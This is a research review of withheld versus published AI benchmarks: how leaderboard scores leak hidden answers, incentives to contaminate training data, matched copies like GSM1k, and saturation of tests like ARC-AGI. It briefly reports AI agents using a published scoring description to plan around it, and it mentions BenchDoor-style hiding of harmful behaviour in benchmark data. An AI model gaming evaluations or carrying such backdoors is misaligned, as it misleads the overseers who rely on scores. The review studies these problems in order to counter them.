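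*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a fuller model with the same two causes of decay. In the model, a question is most useful when its difficulty is close to what the best models can manage and developers have had little exposure to it. A saturated question therefore reveals nothing, however secret it is, and neither does one that every model fails. The evaluator can renew the test with new questions, but writing hard ones takes scarce experts, so each replacement costs more as models improve. Fast progress therefore shortens the life of each question and raises the cost of replacing it.

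Esposito and Zhang support the assumption about costs with pay data from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. These experts generally earned more per hour than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This fits the assumption, but the data cover AI training work as well as evaluation, so they don't give the price of a new test question.

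The model also shows that evaluators who receive only part of a test's benefit to society invest too little in keeping it valid, which is a formal argument for public funding. Withholding a test could increase the evaluator's share but reduce the total benefit. The model treats the share as fixed, so it does not determine which effect is larger.

Esposito and Zhang recommend hiding the live questions and publishing the procedures. Their mathematics adds little support for publishing the procedures, because that conclusion follows immediately from their assumptions that open procedures make evaluators more accountable and that accountable evaluators renew their tests better. Their model also omits a drawback of publication that appeared in the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI's agents used a published description of the scoring to plan around it.

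### How scores give away hidden answers

In the worked example, leakage reduces a test's value by the same fraction every time. In reality, that fraction depends partly on how often the evaluator uses the test, because the developer learns a little about the hidden answers from each score.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine-learning competitions such as those on Kaggle. Entrants can see the test questions but not the correct answers, and they can submit answers repeatedly, receiving a score each time. This lets an entrant raise their score without knowing anything about the subject. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, the entrant can submit many random lists of answers and keep those that score above 50%. Each of these lists agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, so a list made from their majority answer to each question agrees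 more often still.

If 4,000 questions determine the score, an entrant could submit 1,000 random lists of answers and combine the better-scoring half into a list that would score roughly 61%, but would still average 50% on any other questions. Blum and Hardt simulated this attack with 12,000 random answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. The combined list scored much higher on those 4,000 than on the other 8,000, where it did no better than guessing.

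Their remedy is a rule called the Ladder. Entrants learn the score of a new submission only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the previous best. Most random lists of answers then reveal almost nothing, and each improvement makes the next one less likely. The practical version sets the margin at about one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best, so organisers don't have to choose it.

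On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack's error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes it ten times larger. Under the Ladder, the worst possible error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number, so the same increase raises it by about 26%. No practical method could keep every score accurate through so many rounds of guessing. The Ladder avoids this limit because it guarantees accuracy only for each entrant's best score.

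This guarantee is weak unless the test has many questions. With 1,000 submissions and only 100 questions, the formula allows an error of more than 40 percentage points, even before including constant factors, which the theory leaves unspecified. Many withheld tests of frontier models are about this small. The Ladder may still work well on them, but the theorem gives little reason to expect it.

The Ladder can also fail if one entrant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Questions with more possible answers, such as those that require an exact number instead of a yes or no, help because a random guess is less often right and so reveals less. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) examines this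 benefit in theory and experiments.

Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore a Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions. The ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's own because there had been little overfitting to correct. They suggest that overfitting is sometimes mild because many entrants use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best, which is roughly what the Ladder would let them do. This is reassuring about ordinary competitors, but it doesn't show how much a determined one could exploit the leaderboard.

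A frontier developer can't use the random-guessing attack directly on a fully withheld test, because it can't choose answers to questions it can't see. But it can submit many versions of a model and keep the one with the highest score, as Meta reportedly did on Chatbot Arena. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the ARC Prize organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged that this created a risk of overfitting.

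An evaluator can reduce this kind of inflation by using more tasks, but *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that halving the expected inflation of the top score takes about four times as many. For example, if a model can solve half of all tasks of a certain kind, its score has a standard error of 5 points on 100 of them and 2.5 points on 400. For developers who tune and score a system on the same questions, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes repeatedly splitting the existing questions in two, using one part to choose a version and the other to score it. This makes the reported score less inflated, provided that the developer follows the procedure.

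The Ladder would suit some evaluators poorly because it hides the score of any model that fails to beat its predecessor, and a safety evaluator may most want to report that result. The Ladder makes more sense for private testing before release, when the developer is choosing between versions and the public doesn't need to see every score.

### Testing on randomly chosen tasks

A developer can also learn what abilities a test measures and train for those without seeing the questions. The model does improve at those abilities, but the developer may neglect others that matter to users. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues modelled whether secrecy can prevent this.

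The model is a game between an evaluator and an AI developer. The evaluator wants AI models to do well on every task that matters to society, with more weight on the tasks people need more often. The developer wants the highest published score. Neither necessarily knows every task that matters. The evaluator moves first by announcing how it will choose and score tasks. The developer then decides what to train its AI model to do, and the evaluator runs the test.

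If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer trains for that list. Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator doesn't know every task that matters, no fixed list is guaranteed to produce the best model for society. Their proof supposes that the list omits a task important enough to outweigh everything on it. The proof shows that publishing a list can fail, but not how often it does.

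Suppose the evaluator keeps its tasks secret and tests the model on one drawn at random. The developer does best by preparing for every task it thinks might be included, with more effort on the more likely ones. For example, suppose ten abilities matter equally but the evaluator can test only six. The developer trains for just those six if the evaluator publishes the list, but if the list is secret and the developer believes all ten are equally likely to be on it, it trains for all ten, including the four that the evaluator cannot test.

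Secrecy works partly as a bluff in this example. It gets the developer to use its own knowledge of what matters, but only because the developer overestimates the evaluator. A developer that correctly guessed the six abilities would train for those six, as if the evaluator had published them.

Truong and colleagues also show that if the developer's beliefs are wrong, society loses at most 4B times the distance between what the developer expects on the test and what matters to society. B is the largest difference between two models' scores on any task, and the distance runs from 0 for identical priorities to 1 for no overlap. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the distance is 0.1, society loses at most 0.4. The loss can never exceed B, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 0.25, which means the developer's expectations must already be close to society's priorities.

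Testing an AI model on a single task also gives a very noisy score. Using more tasks reduces the noise but reveals more to the developer, who in this formal model sees the chosen tasks after each round. The developer gradually learns what the evaluator tends to test and narrows its training accordingly. With 400 possible tasks, the upper limit on society's loss after ten rounds is about a tenth of B if each round uses one task, and about two-thirds of B if each round uses eight.

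New tasks can reverse this, but only if they change what the test covers. New questions about the same abilities prevent memorisation but give the developer no reason to train more broadly. The evaluator in the model looks for neglected abilities, for instance by studying users' complaints, and shifts part of its test towards them each round. If it does this faster than the developer learns the test's remaining biases, the developer's incentives move back towards what society wants. An evaluator that finds gaps faster can also reveal more tasks each round without undoing this effect, because what the developer learns goes out of date sooner.

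Truong and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation built from the answers of 48 AI systems to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions in many subjects. They used these answers to estimate eight skills and gave a simulated evaluator knowledge of four. Over 200 rounds without new coverage, the developer's training drifted away from what society wanted, and it drifted faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With new coverage, the drift peaked and then declined. The skills were estimated from real data, but the simulated developer behaved as the theory assumes, so the simulation doesn't test whether real developers respond this way.

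Real evaluators may add coverage too slowly. Truong and colleagues note that Stanford's HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year. They acknowledge that their results depend on developers' beliefs, which are hard to measure.

Their developer cares only about its average score, and this assumption may make random testing look better than it is. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) models a risk-averse developer and finds that the expected reward must be higher on a noisier benchmark to produce the same investment. Such a developer might respond to an unpredictable test by investing less in improving its score.

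### A game between developers over contamination

The choice to contaminate also depends on what rival developers do. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained a set of French and English language models at Inria, France's national computer science institute. They chose not to remove test questions from their training data because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers had not removed such questions thoroughly or had not disclosed their data.

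They then modelled the incentives as a game. Each developer chooses a level of contamination, c, between 0 and 1. Its payoff is:

m × (c − average c of the other developers) − αc − βp(c) − γ

The first term is the advantage in benchmark scores over rivals. The term αc is the damage contamination does to the model's general quality, and βp(c) is the penalty times the probability of getting caught. The fixed amount γ is subtracted only if c is above zero.

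A developer can't change its rivals' average, so that part of the payoff doesn't affect its choice. If the advantage per unit of contamination, m, is no greater than the damage, α, no developer contaminates. If m is greater, every developer may choose the same positive level of contamination, provided the gain covers the risk of detection and the fixed cost.

Suppose that m = 1, α = 0.4, β = 1, γ = 0.05 and the probability of detection is c². Each developer then does best by choosing c = 0.3. Because they all do so, nobody gains an advantage, and each gets a payoff of −0.26. If nobody contaminated, they would all get 0, but any one of them could then gain by starting. Either doubling the penalty or halving m would make abstaining the best choice.

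Withholding a test reduces m. It can also make contamination of published tests easier to detect, since a much higher score on a published test than on a comparable withheld one suggests contamination. But a withheld test changes incentives only to the extent that customers and investors pay attention to it. If they keep judging models by published scores, developers still benefit from contaminating those tests.

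Godey and colleagues think the industry more likely than not has an incentive to contaminate. But they don't estimate m, α or the risk of detection, so this is their judgement rather than a result of the game. They also warn that the straight-line relation between contamination and advantage doesn't match their own experiments at high levels.

Contamination can rise without anyone intending it, because the automatic filters developers use to select high-quality training text can favor benchmark questions. Godey and colleagues hid 35 questions from three benchmarks among nearly 100,000 web documents and ran four of these filters. One filter ranked every question from two of the benchmarks in its top 5%. A developer that kept only that 5% would make these questions about 20 times more common in its training data. Penalties for cheating would do little to prevent this, because the developer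 may not know it has happened.

An evaluator can also make contamination less rewarding without hiding anything, by changing how it combines scores. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to reach the top of its leaderboard. On BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 24 tasks with scores for 4,507 models, the median model needed 13 tasks if the leaderboard used average scores and 22 if it used the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the tasks.

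When scores are averaged, a huge gain on a few tasks can make up for weak results elsewhere. Win rates limit that gain because a model can do no better on a task than beat every rival, so it has to do well on almost every task. Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a task's data can make a model rank first on that task. Their medians also include many weak models, and a developer whose model is already near the top would need to train on fewer tasks than the median. Still, changing the scoring rule costs an evaluator very little compared with writing new questions.

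### A simulated market for AI evaluation

Most of these models include only an evaluator and developers, but users, investors and regulators also respond to test scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) simulates all five together. It shares three authors with *Strategic Evaluation*, so the two studies are not independent.

The simulation has six developers, one evaluator, 51 groups of users, four types of funder, a regulator and the news media. Each developer's model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. Over 40 monthly rounds, developers decide how to spend their budgets, the evaluator publishes scores, and the others react. Developers, funders and the regulator are controlled by language models in some runs and by fixed rules in others.

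Each of the 13 benchmarks weights the six abilities differently, and developers gradually infer these weights from their scores. Dave and colleagues compared five levels of disclosure by measuring the gap between a model's score on each benchmark and the satisfaction of the users whose needs are closest to what that benchmark tests.

| Condition | What the evaluator withholds |
|---|---|
| All published | Nothing |
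| Mixed | Two benchmarks fully and three partly; eight are published |
| Mostly withheld | Most of the test content |
| All withheld | All 13 benchmarks, whose hidden versions weight the abilities differently from the published ones |
| Control | All 13 benchmarks, with the same weights as the published versions |

When language models made the decisions, withholding all test content instead of publishing it all narrowed the gap on 10 benchmarks and widened it on three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. There were ten runs per condition, and the gap on those three benchmarks widened in every run. With fixed rules and 50 runs per condition, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks and widened on the same three, as well as slightly on Adversarial Robustness.

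The Clinical Reasoning benchmark shows how secrecy can backfire. Its published version bases 65% of the score on knowledge. But the 13 benchmarks together reward reasoning more than knowledge, so developers invest more in reasoning and become better at it. The withheld version shifts some weight from knowledge to reasoning. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on reasoning and 0.6 on knowledge. Moving 10% of the total weight from knowledge to reasoning raises its score by 0.02, although the model is no better and its medical users are no more satisfied.

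The difference in weights produced this pattern. In the control condition, where the weights stayed the same, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce. Dave and colleagues also scored the models from the end of the rule-based runs with the other set of weights, and this change in scoring accounted for 93% to 96% of the change in the gap. On 11 of the 13 benchmarks, they found no detectable effect from changes in what developers had built.

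The narrower gaps are therefore poor evidence that secrecy leads developers to build better models. *Strategic Evaluation* predicts that a secret test will make developers train more broadly, but in these runs secrecy mostly changed the scores and left the models much the same. The simulation represents secrecy differently from the paper, so it doesn't refute the prediction. Its developers can still infer the weights from their scores, and nobody instructs them to game the withheld tests.

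Dave and colleagues are careful about what the simulation can support, and write that it "predicts no real market". They list four main limits:

- It represents secrecy mainly as a change in weights, which lumps together memorised questions, training for a type of task, and differences in how the evaluator wrote the withheld version.
- The researchers chose the six abilities, and a different set could change which gaps widen.
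- The market has a fixed set of six developers who compete on public leaderboards, so the results may not apply where buyers run their own trials.
- The researchers also defined what satisfies users. If they count only users who care most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switch between narrowing and widening.

The split of ten and three thus results from the researchers' choices and can't be used to estimate how many real benchmarks would improve if evaluators withheld them. When the researchers included a benchmark of specialist expertise from the start, the gap never widened on Clinical or Legal Reasoning in the rule-based runs. It widened on Instruction Following whichever set of benchmarks they used.

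A withheld test may measure something slightly different from the published test it replaces. Evaluators can check for this before relying on the withheld test by having experts classify the questions in both tests by the abilities they require. If a withheld medical test requires less medical knowledge than the published one, higher scores on it don't mean that models have become better at medicine.

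## Experiments that compare published tests with withheld ones

In the simulated market, withholding a test changed scores mainly because the withheld version measured a slightly different mix of abilities. Differences between tests also complicate experiments on real models. A model may score lower on a withheld test because it trained on the published one, or because the withheld test is harder. The best experiments try to rule out a difference in difficulty before drawing conclusions about the effect of training on the published test.

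### How a matched copy works

A matched copy is a withheld test that researchers build to match a published one. They write new questions of the same kind, check that people find the two sets equally hard, and run the same models on both with the same harness. If the tests are equivalent, a model that has seen neither should score about the same on each, so a higher score on the published test is a sign that the score is inflated.

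The main threat to this method is that the copy may simply be harder. Researchers can check with older models whose training data predate the published test. These models can't have seen either set, so a gap in their scores reflects a difference in difficulty. The inflation of a newer model's score is then roughly:

(P − W) − (P₀ − W₀)

P and W are the newer model's scores on the published test and the withheld copy, and P₀ and W₀ are the older model's. Suppose the newer model scores 80% and 70%, and the older one 40% and 36%. The older model's four-point gap comes from the withheld copy being harder, so the other six points of the newer model's ten-point gap are inflation.

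This correction assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when the older model is much weaker. A model that can solve almost nothing will show no gap between the two tests even if one is far harder.

### GSM1k and its shrinking gap

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how Scale AI built a matched set of new problems called GSM1k. Writers looked at three GSM8k problems at a time and, without help from language models, wrote new ones that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if their answer differed from the intended one. Of the 2,108 drafts,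 1,205 passed this and later checks. Scale AI paid its annotators about $180,000, or roughly $150 for each problem it kept.

People found the two sets hard to tell apart. When 19 annotators tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a timed trial, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. GSM1k may therefore be slightly easier, but the participants solved only about 60 problems from each set, too few to rule out a modest difference either way. The check with two older models was weaker still, because one of them, GPT-2, solved less than 1% of either set.

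Zhang and colleagues ran more than 60 models on both tests, then repeated the comparison with a prompt that used different worked examples and a different answer format.

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Gap in points | Gap with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
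| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Yi-6B-Chat had the largest gap with the main prompt. The largest of more than 60 noisy gaps is probably an overestimate, and this one shrank with the other prompt. Changing the prompt affected DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL even more, taking it from 3 points better on the copy to 6 points worse. Its GSM8k score rose from 19% to 76%, presumably because the standard scoring had rejected many correct answers for being in the wrong format. Evaluators should therefore try more than one harness before they treat a gap as a property of the model.

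The most capable models had little or no gap. With tests of this size, chance could move GPT-4o's gap by about 2 points in either direction, so a small amount of inflation remains possible. The result also doesn't show that OpenAI kept GSM8k out of its training data. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models can solve the problems whether or not they have seen them. Their evidence is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data of that model alone. The best models were also already close to the maximum score on GSM8k, so memorised answers had little room to raise their scores.

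In May 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported drops of up to 13 points on a copy with 1,250 problems. In the final version of the paper, from November, the copy had 1,205 problems and the largest drop was 8 points. Models could also write up to 1,000 tokens instead of 256, because the lower limit had cut off some answers before the model finished its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues do not say that this change explains the smaller drop. It could explain part of it if the copy's problems tended to draw longer answers, since the old limit would then have lowered scores more on the copy.

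### A stricter copy of TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, copied part of it and called the result a retro-holdout, meaning a held-out test that researchers create after the original is already public. They accepted the copy only once it had passed four checks:

- Three models from before TruthfulQA's release scored about the same on both sets.
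- A classifier that they trained to tell the sets apart did little better than guessing, with 53.7% accuracy.
- People could not reliably pick the new question out of three. The 23 participants succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.
- The questions within each set were about as similar in meaning as they would be if someone had mixed the two sets at random.

Haimes and colleagues ran twenty models on both sets and found scores on the published test inflated by up to 16 points. GPT-3.5 scored 13.1 points lower on the copy and GPT-4 scored 11.1 points lower, so leading models were affected, unlike on GSM1k. One plausible reason is that a capable model can work out an arithmetic problem from scratch, while its answer to a question about a misconception depends more on its training data, so having seen the test would help more.

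Passing the four checks means only that the researchers did not detect a difference, which is more likely with small samples. The estimated difference in difficulty was uncertain by 7 or 8 points in either direction for two of the three older models, and by about 3 points for the third. A slightly harder copy could therefore explain much of a small gap, but it is less likely to explain a gap of 16 points.

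Haimes and colleagues also interpret their results as proof that developers will game tests unless somebody supervises them. The gap is good evidence that exposure raised the scores, but it can't show intent. Godey and colleagues found that automatic filters can favour benchmark questions without anyone at the developer noticing.

Some tests can't be copied in this way. TruthfulQA's adversarial questions were selected because a particular version of GPT-3 got them wrong. Haimes and colleagues had to leave these questions out because that version is no longer available. Any test whose questions were selected using one model's mistakes will have the same problem once the developer retires that model.

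Haimes and colleagues also applied their checks to the 50 GSM1k problems that Scale AI had published. The classifier distinguished these problems from GSM8k problems slightly better than chance, and the two sets differed in how similar their problems were to one another. Neither result shows that the GSM1k problems were harder. Zhang and colleagues later corrected their list of examples because it had mistakenly included problems from an unfinished version of GSM1k, so some of the problems that Haimes and colleagues examined may never have been in the final test.

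Scale AI kept the rest of GSM1k secret, so outsiders could not repeat the checks on it, although the company gave the paper's peer reviewers the full set. Haimes and colleagues published their own replica test, so anyone can examine it. But they guarantee it only for models whose training data end before January 2024, when parts of it began to appear on the web.

### Memory, practice and content

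A model may score differently on published and withheld tests because it memorised the published questions, because it practised on many similar tasks, or because the tests differ in content. Different comparisons help to identify each cause.

| Cause | Comparison that helps to identify it |
|---|---|
| Memorised items | The original questions against the same questions with new wording or numbers |
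| Practice on the same type of task | New tasks of a familiar type against new tasks of an unfamiliar type |
| A real difference in content | Scores on both tests from people, and from models too old to have seen either |

Comparing a published test with a closely matched withheld one shows very little about how much a model has practised on similar problems. If a developer trains a model on thousands of other arithmetic problems, its scores on the published GSM8k and the withheld GSM1k should both rise, and the gap between them will stay about the same. Practice creates a gap mainly when the withheld test covers something the model has practised less.

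Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they have trained on, so Zhang and colleagues looked for memorisation by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8k. Models that assigned it a higher probability generally had larger gaps between their published and withheld test scores, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a fairly low probability. The researchers suggest that rewarding correct reasoning steps during its training leaked GSM8k's solutions without its questions. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their training data contained a few GSM8k problems. Developers can also create a gap without any leak by keeping the best-scoring of several versions of a model, as Meta reportedly did on Chatbot Arena.

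Researchers have also tested whether training on reworded test questions raises scores. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate new training examples from test questions, then trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, on them. Scores on the original tests rose on all three tasks they tried, even after they removed the generated examples most similar to the originals. They also cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which training on rephrased or translated test questions inflated scores. A developer that filters out close matches may therefore still train on material that raises its model's score.

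It is hard to tell how much of this increase comes from memory, because scores also rose when the models trained only on separate practice questions. Wu and colleagues designed the experiment to show how an attacker could hide harmful behaviour in benchmark data. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model on rewritten questions from the published test and another on an equal number of unrelated questions of the same type, then run both on the published test and a matched test with different questions. If the first model outperformed the second only on the published test, the gain would come from that test's particular questions. Equal improvement by both models on both tests would be better explained by practice.

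Godey and colleagues deliberately continued training their own models on a mix that included the test questions of several benchmarks. Scores on those benchmarks rose to a competitive level, but scores also rose on other benchmarks whose questions had been left out of this stage. Some of what the models learned must have carried over, perhaps habits that help on multiple-choice tests. The same could happen with a withheld test matched to a published one, in which case the gap between the two scores would understate how much the training had inflated the published score. Even when test questions made up 75% of the mix, the models only moderately outperformed comparable open models, and their ordinary writing got somewhat worse.

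### Comparisons on coding tests

Coding benchmarks offer newer comparisons, but most are less closely matched than GSM1k. In SWE-bench, models repair real software from public repositories, the online folders that hold a project's code. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) presents a similar benchmark that its creators keep updating with newer tasks. With identical settings, the same systems scored much higher on SWE-bench than on the new benchmark. This difference could reflect any of the three causes, as well as the broken items in SWE-bench.

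A comparison within the new benchmark is more informative. The best combination of agent and model solved 22.96% of the tasks from repositories that SWE-bench had used, and 18.89% of the 1,103 tasks from other repositories. The second group had less code and fewer files, so one might have expected it to be easier. All the tasks were new, so memorised SWE-bench answers are an unlikely explanation. The model may instead have been more familiar with the first group's code, perhaps because of training aimed at SWE-bench, or simply because SWE-bench used popular projects that people discuss widely online. The gap is only about 4 percentage points for a single system, so it is suggestive at best.

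*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) divides its 1,865 problems into three parts:

- 731 public problems from open repositories, which anyone can download
- 276 commercial problems from start-ups' private code, which the creators keep secret for legal reasons but report scores on
- 858 held-out problems, also secret, which mirror the public part but come from different repositories

A lower score on the commercial part than on the public part is weak evidence of contamination. The start-ups' code was never on the open web, but private business software may also be harder to repair than open-source projects, or just different. The held-out part, which is reserved for future tests of overfitting, is a much better match for the public part. But its unfamiliar repositories could still lower the scores of a model that had never seen any of the public problems.

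With samples of this size, chance alone could give a model that solves about half the problems a gap of up to 5 points between the public and held-out parts, and up to 7 points between the public and commercial parts. Smaller gaps are weak evidence about any one model, though a consistent pattern across many models would be more convincing.

Evaluators can avoid much of the problem of matching new questions to old ones by setting questions aside before they publish anything. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) did this for a benchmark of Thai law in *NitiBench+*. They published a validation set and withheld a test set with the same structure, with 500 questions balanced across 17 areas of law, which they used to rank 33 models. Both sets come from the same court decisions and the same process, so nobody has to imitate the style of questions written years earlier. If a model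 later does much better on the published set, prior exposure to those questions will be a more likely explanation than a difference in difficulty, so evaluators can treat the gap as a warning. However, the test set has only 29 or 30 questions in each area, so inflated scores would be easier to detect overall than in a single area such as family law.

### What a gap is worth to an evaluator

A withheld test is most valuable when it changes a decision. Math-Shepherd, a small model specialised in mathematics, beat Claude 3 Opus by 2.4 points on the published GSM8k but lost by 7 on the withheld GSM1k. Anyone who chose between them on the published scores would have picked the worse model for new problems. With the other prompt, Claude 3 Opus led by 1 point on GSM8k and by 9 on GSM1k. This information is worth paying an evaluator for, because nobody could get it from the published test.

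GSM1k added much less to a comparison of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by 3.3 points on GSM8k and 3.4 on GSM1k. GSM1k gave some reassurance that the published scores were sound, but an evaluator only needs to establish that once for each pair of models. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which is based on GSM1k, has been labeled "deprecated" since January 2025, eight months after the first results.

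If every model's score is inflated by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and a buyer comparing models is little affected. Safety evaluators may still need the withheld test, because they often have to judge whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. Ten points of inflation could make a model look dangerous when it isn't, or make its safeguards look better than they are.

An evaluator can estimate the gap with a small withheld test before paying for a full one. If a published test has 1,300 questions and models typically solve about 70% of them, a matched test of 200 questions would probably reveal a gap of 10 percentage points but miss one of 5. It would cost about $30,000 at GSM1k's cost per question. If the gap is small, secrecy has made little difference for that model and that test, and the evaluator could publish most of its questions and withhold a few hundred to check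 later models. The gap could still be large on a harder test, or for a model whose developer is less careful with its training data.

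## How long tests stay useful and what they cost to replace

Withholding questions helps keep scores accurate, but an evaluator also needs a test to stay useful long enough to justify the cost of building it. Records of withheld tests suggest that they become obsolete more because models improve than because questions leak, sometimes within months of an expensive test's release.

### Sixty benchmarks compared

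*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) looked for the features of tests that last. The researchers collected 60 text-only benchmarks, many of which large developers had cited in at least five reports, and calculated how saturated each one was. Their index, S, depends on the gap between the best model's score (s₁) and the fifth best's (s₅):

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = e^(−R²)

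SE is the standard error of the gap, which indicates how large a gap chance could easily produce. If the actual gap is much smaller than SE, S is close to 1. Saturation is classed as high when S is at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%. Akhtar and colleagues put the standard error at 3.4 points, so R is about 0.3 and S is 0.92. This standard error is unusually large because they treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n (about 22 for Math-500), which keeps a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With all 500 questions, the standard error would be 0.7 points and S would be 0.14.

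When the researchers tested this choice by using the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. Comparisons between types of test are therefore fairly robust, but the finding that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated depends on this choice.

The definition also requires the top scores to be near the test's ceiling. But the researchers define the ceiling as the highest score so far, so every test meets this condition. LiveBench, whose creators regularly replace its questions to limit contamination, has an S of 0.99 even though the leading models score only about 79%. The test can't separate today's top five models, but a much better model could still score clearly higher.

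Akhtar and colleagues compared 56 public benchmarks with four private ones. They found no meaningful difference in saturation and concluded that hiding test data does not appear to prevent it. Four private tests are far too few to support this conclusion, and the result is compatible with secrecy making a large difference or none. Even if none of the four had been saturated, compared with about half of the public ones, a simple count shows that chance alone would produce such a favourable split about 6% of the time, which misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

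The private and public tests may also differ in difficulty, which the study did not adjust for. If evaluators are more likely to withhold hard tests, private tests could last longer even if secrecy had no effect. Contamination can also distort the index. When one developer trains on a test and its rivals don't, the top scores spread out and the test looks less saturated than it is. Because the study compares tests at one point in time, it measures how close together the top scores are, not how long they took to converge.

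The evidence on authorship is somewhat better. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, although the crowdsourced ones were older overall. Difficulty could again partly explain this, since experts can write harder questions. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that has stayed unsaturated despite long exposure, but this example is out of date. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored over 90% on each of ARC-AGI's first two versions by July 2026, according to Alberto's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

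In the combined analysis, a benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. Age had a modest effect on its own. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tests with more questions were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

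### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The record for ARC-AGI is more detailed because it has had three versions, each with published and withheld parts. The first, from 2019, has 1,000 puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), 800 are public, 100 semi-private and 100 fully private. The foundation reserves the fully private puzzles for systems that can run without a developer's servers.

This version stayed useful for about five years. In a 2020 contest with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles, and by 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5%. Late that year, a preview of OpenAI's o3 did so well on the semi-private puzzles that *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) described the test as approaching saturation. The foundation released the second version in March 2025, and leading models scored above 90% on it within 16 months.

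The second version was still difficult for small, cheap systems. The winner of the 2025 contest, which used a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 24%. A test that no longer works for measuring frontier models can therefore still be useful for other purposes.

The ARC Prize Foundation thinks practice made the first two versions of its ARC-AGI test less useful, even though their withheld puzzles had stayed private. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how this could happen. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers with software and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the model is familiar with puzzles like the withheld ones, although those are still secret.

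As evidence, the foundation points to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 while solving a puzzle. ARC-AGI uses the same numbers for these colors, but the prompt mentioned neither the test nor its color code. The model had evidently learned the format already, which is unsurprising because hundreds of the puzzles are public. The example doesn't show how much this exposure raised the model's score, or whether Google intended it.

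### Unfamiliar games with no instructions

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to make this kind of practice less useful. It consists of simple games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones, which only a few partners receive. The withheld games are harder than the public ones, and most of their mechanics are different.

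The score measures how efficiently a model learns a game. For each level, it is:

(human actions / model's actions)²

The human action count comes from a mid-ranking player among those who finished the level on their first attempt. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes only the first three levels of a five-level game can score at most 40% for that game. A model could win every game using about 30% more actions than the human player and still score only 60% in total, so the total isn't the share of games won.

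For its official leaderboard, the foundation runs models on the semi-private games, gives every model the same short prompt and supplies no tools. It never reports scores on the public games. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human players' moves. Developers and hobbyists can post results from their own harnesses on a separate community leaderboard, but the foundation does not verify those results.

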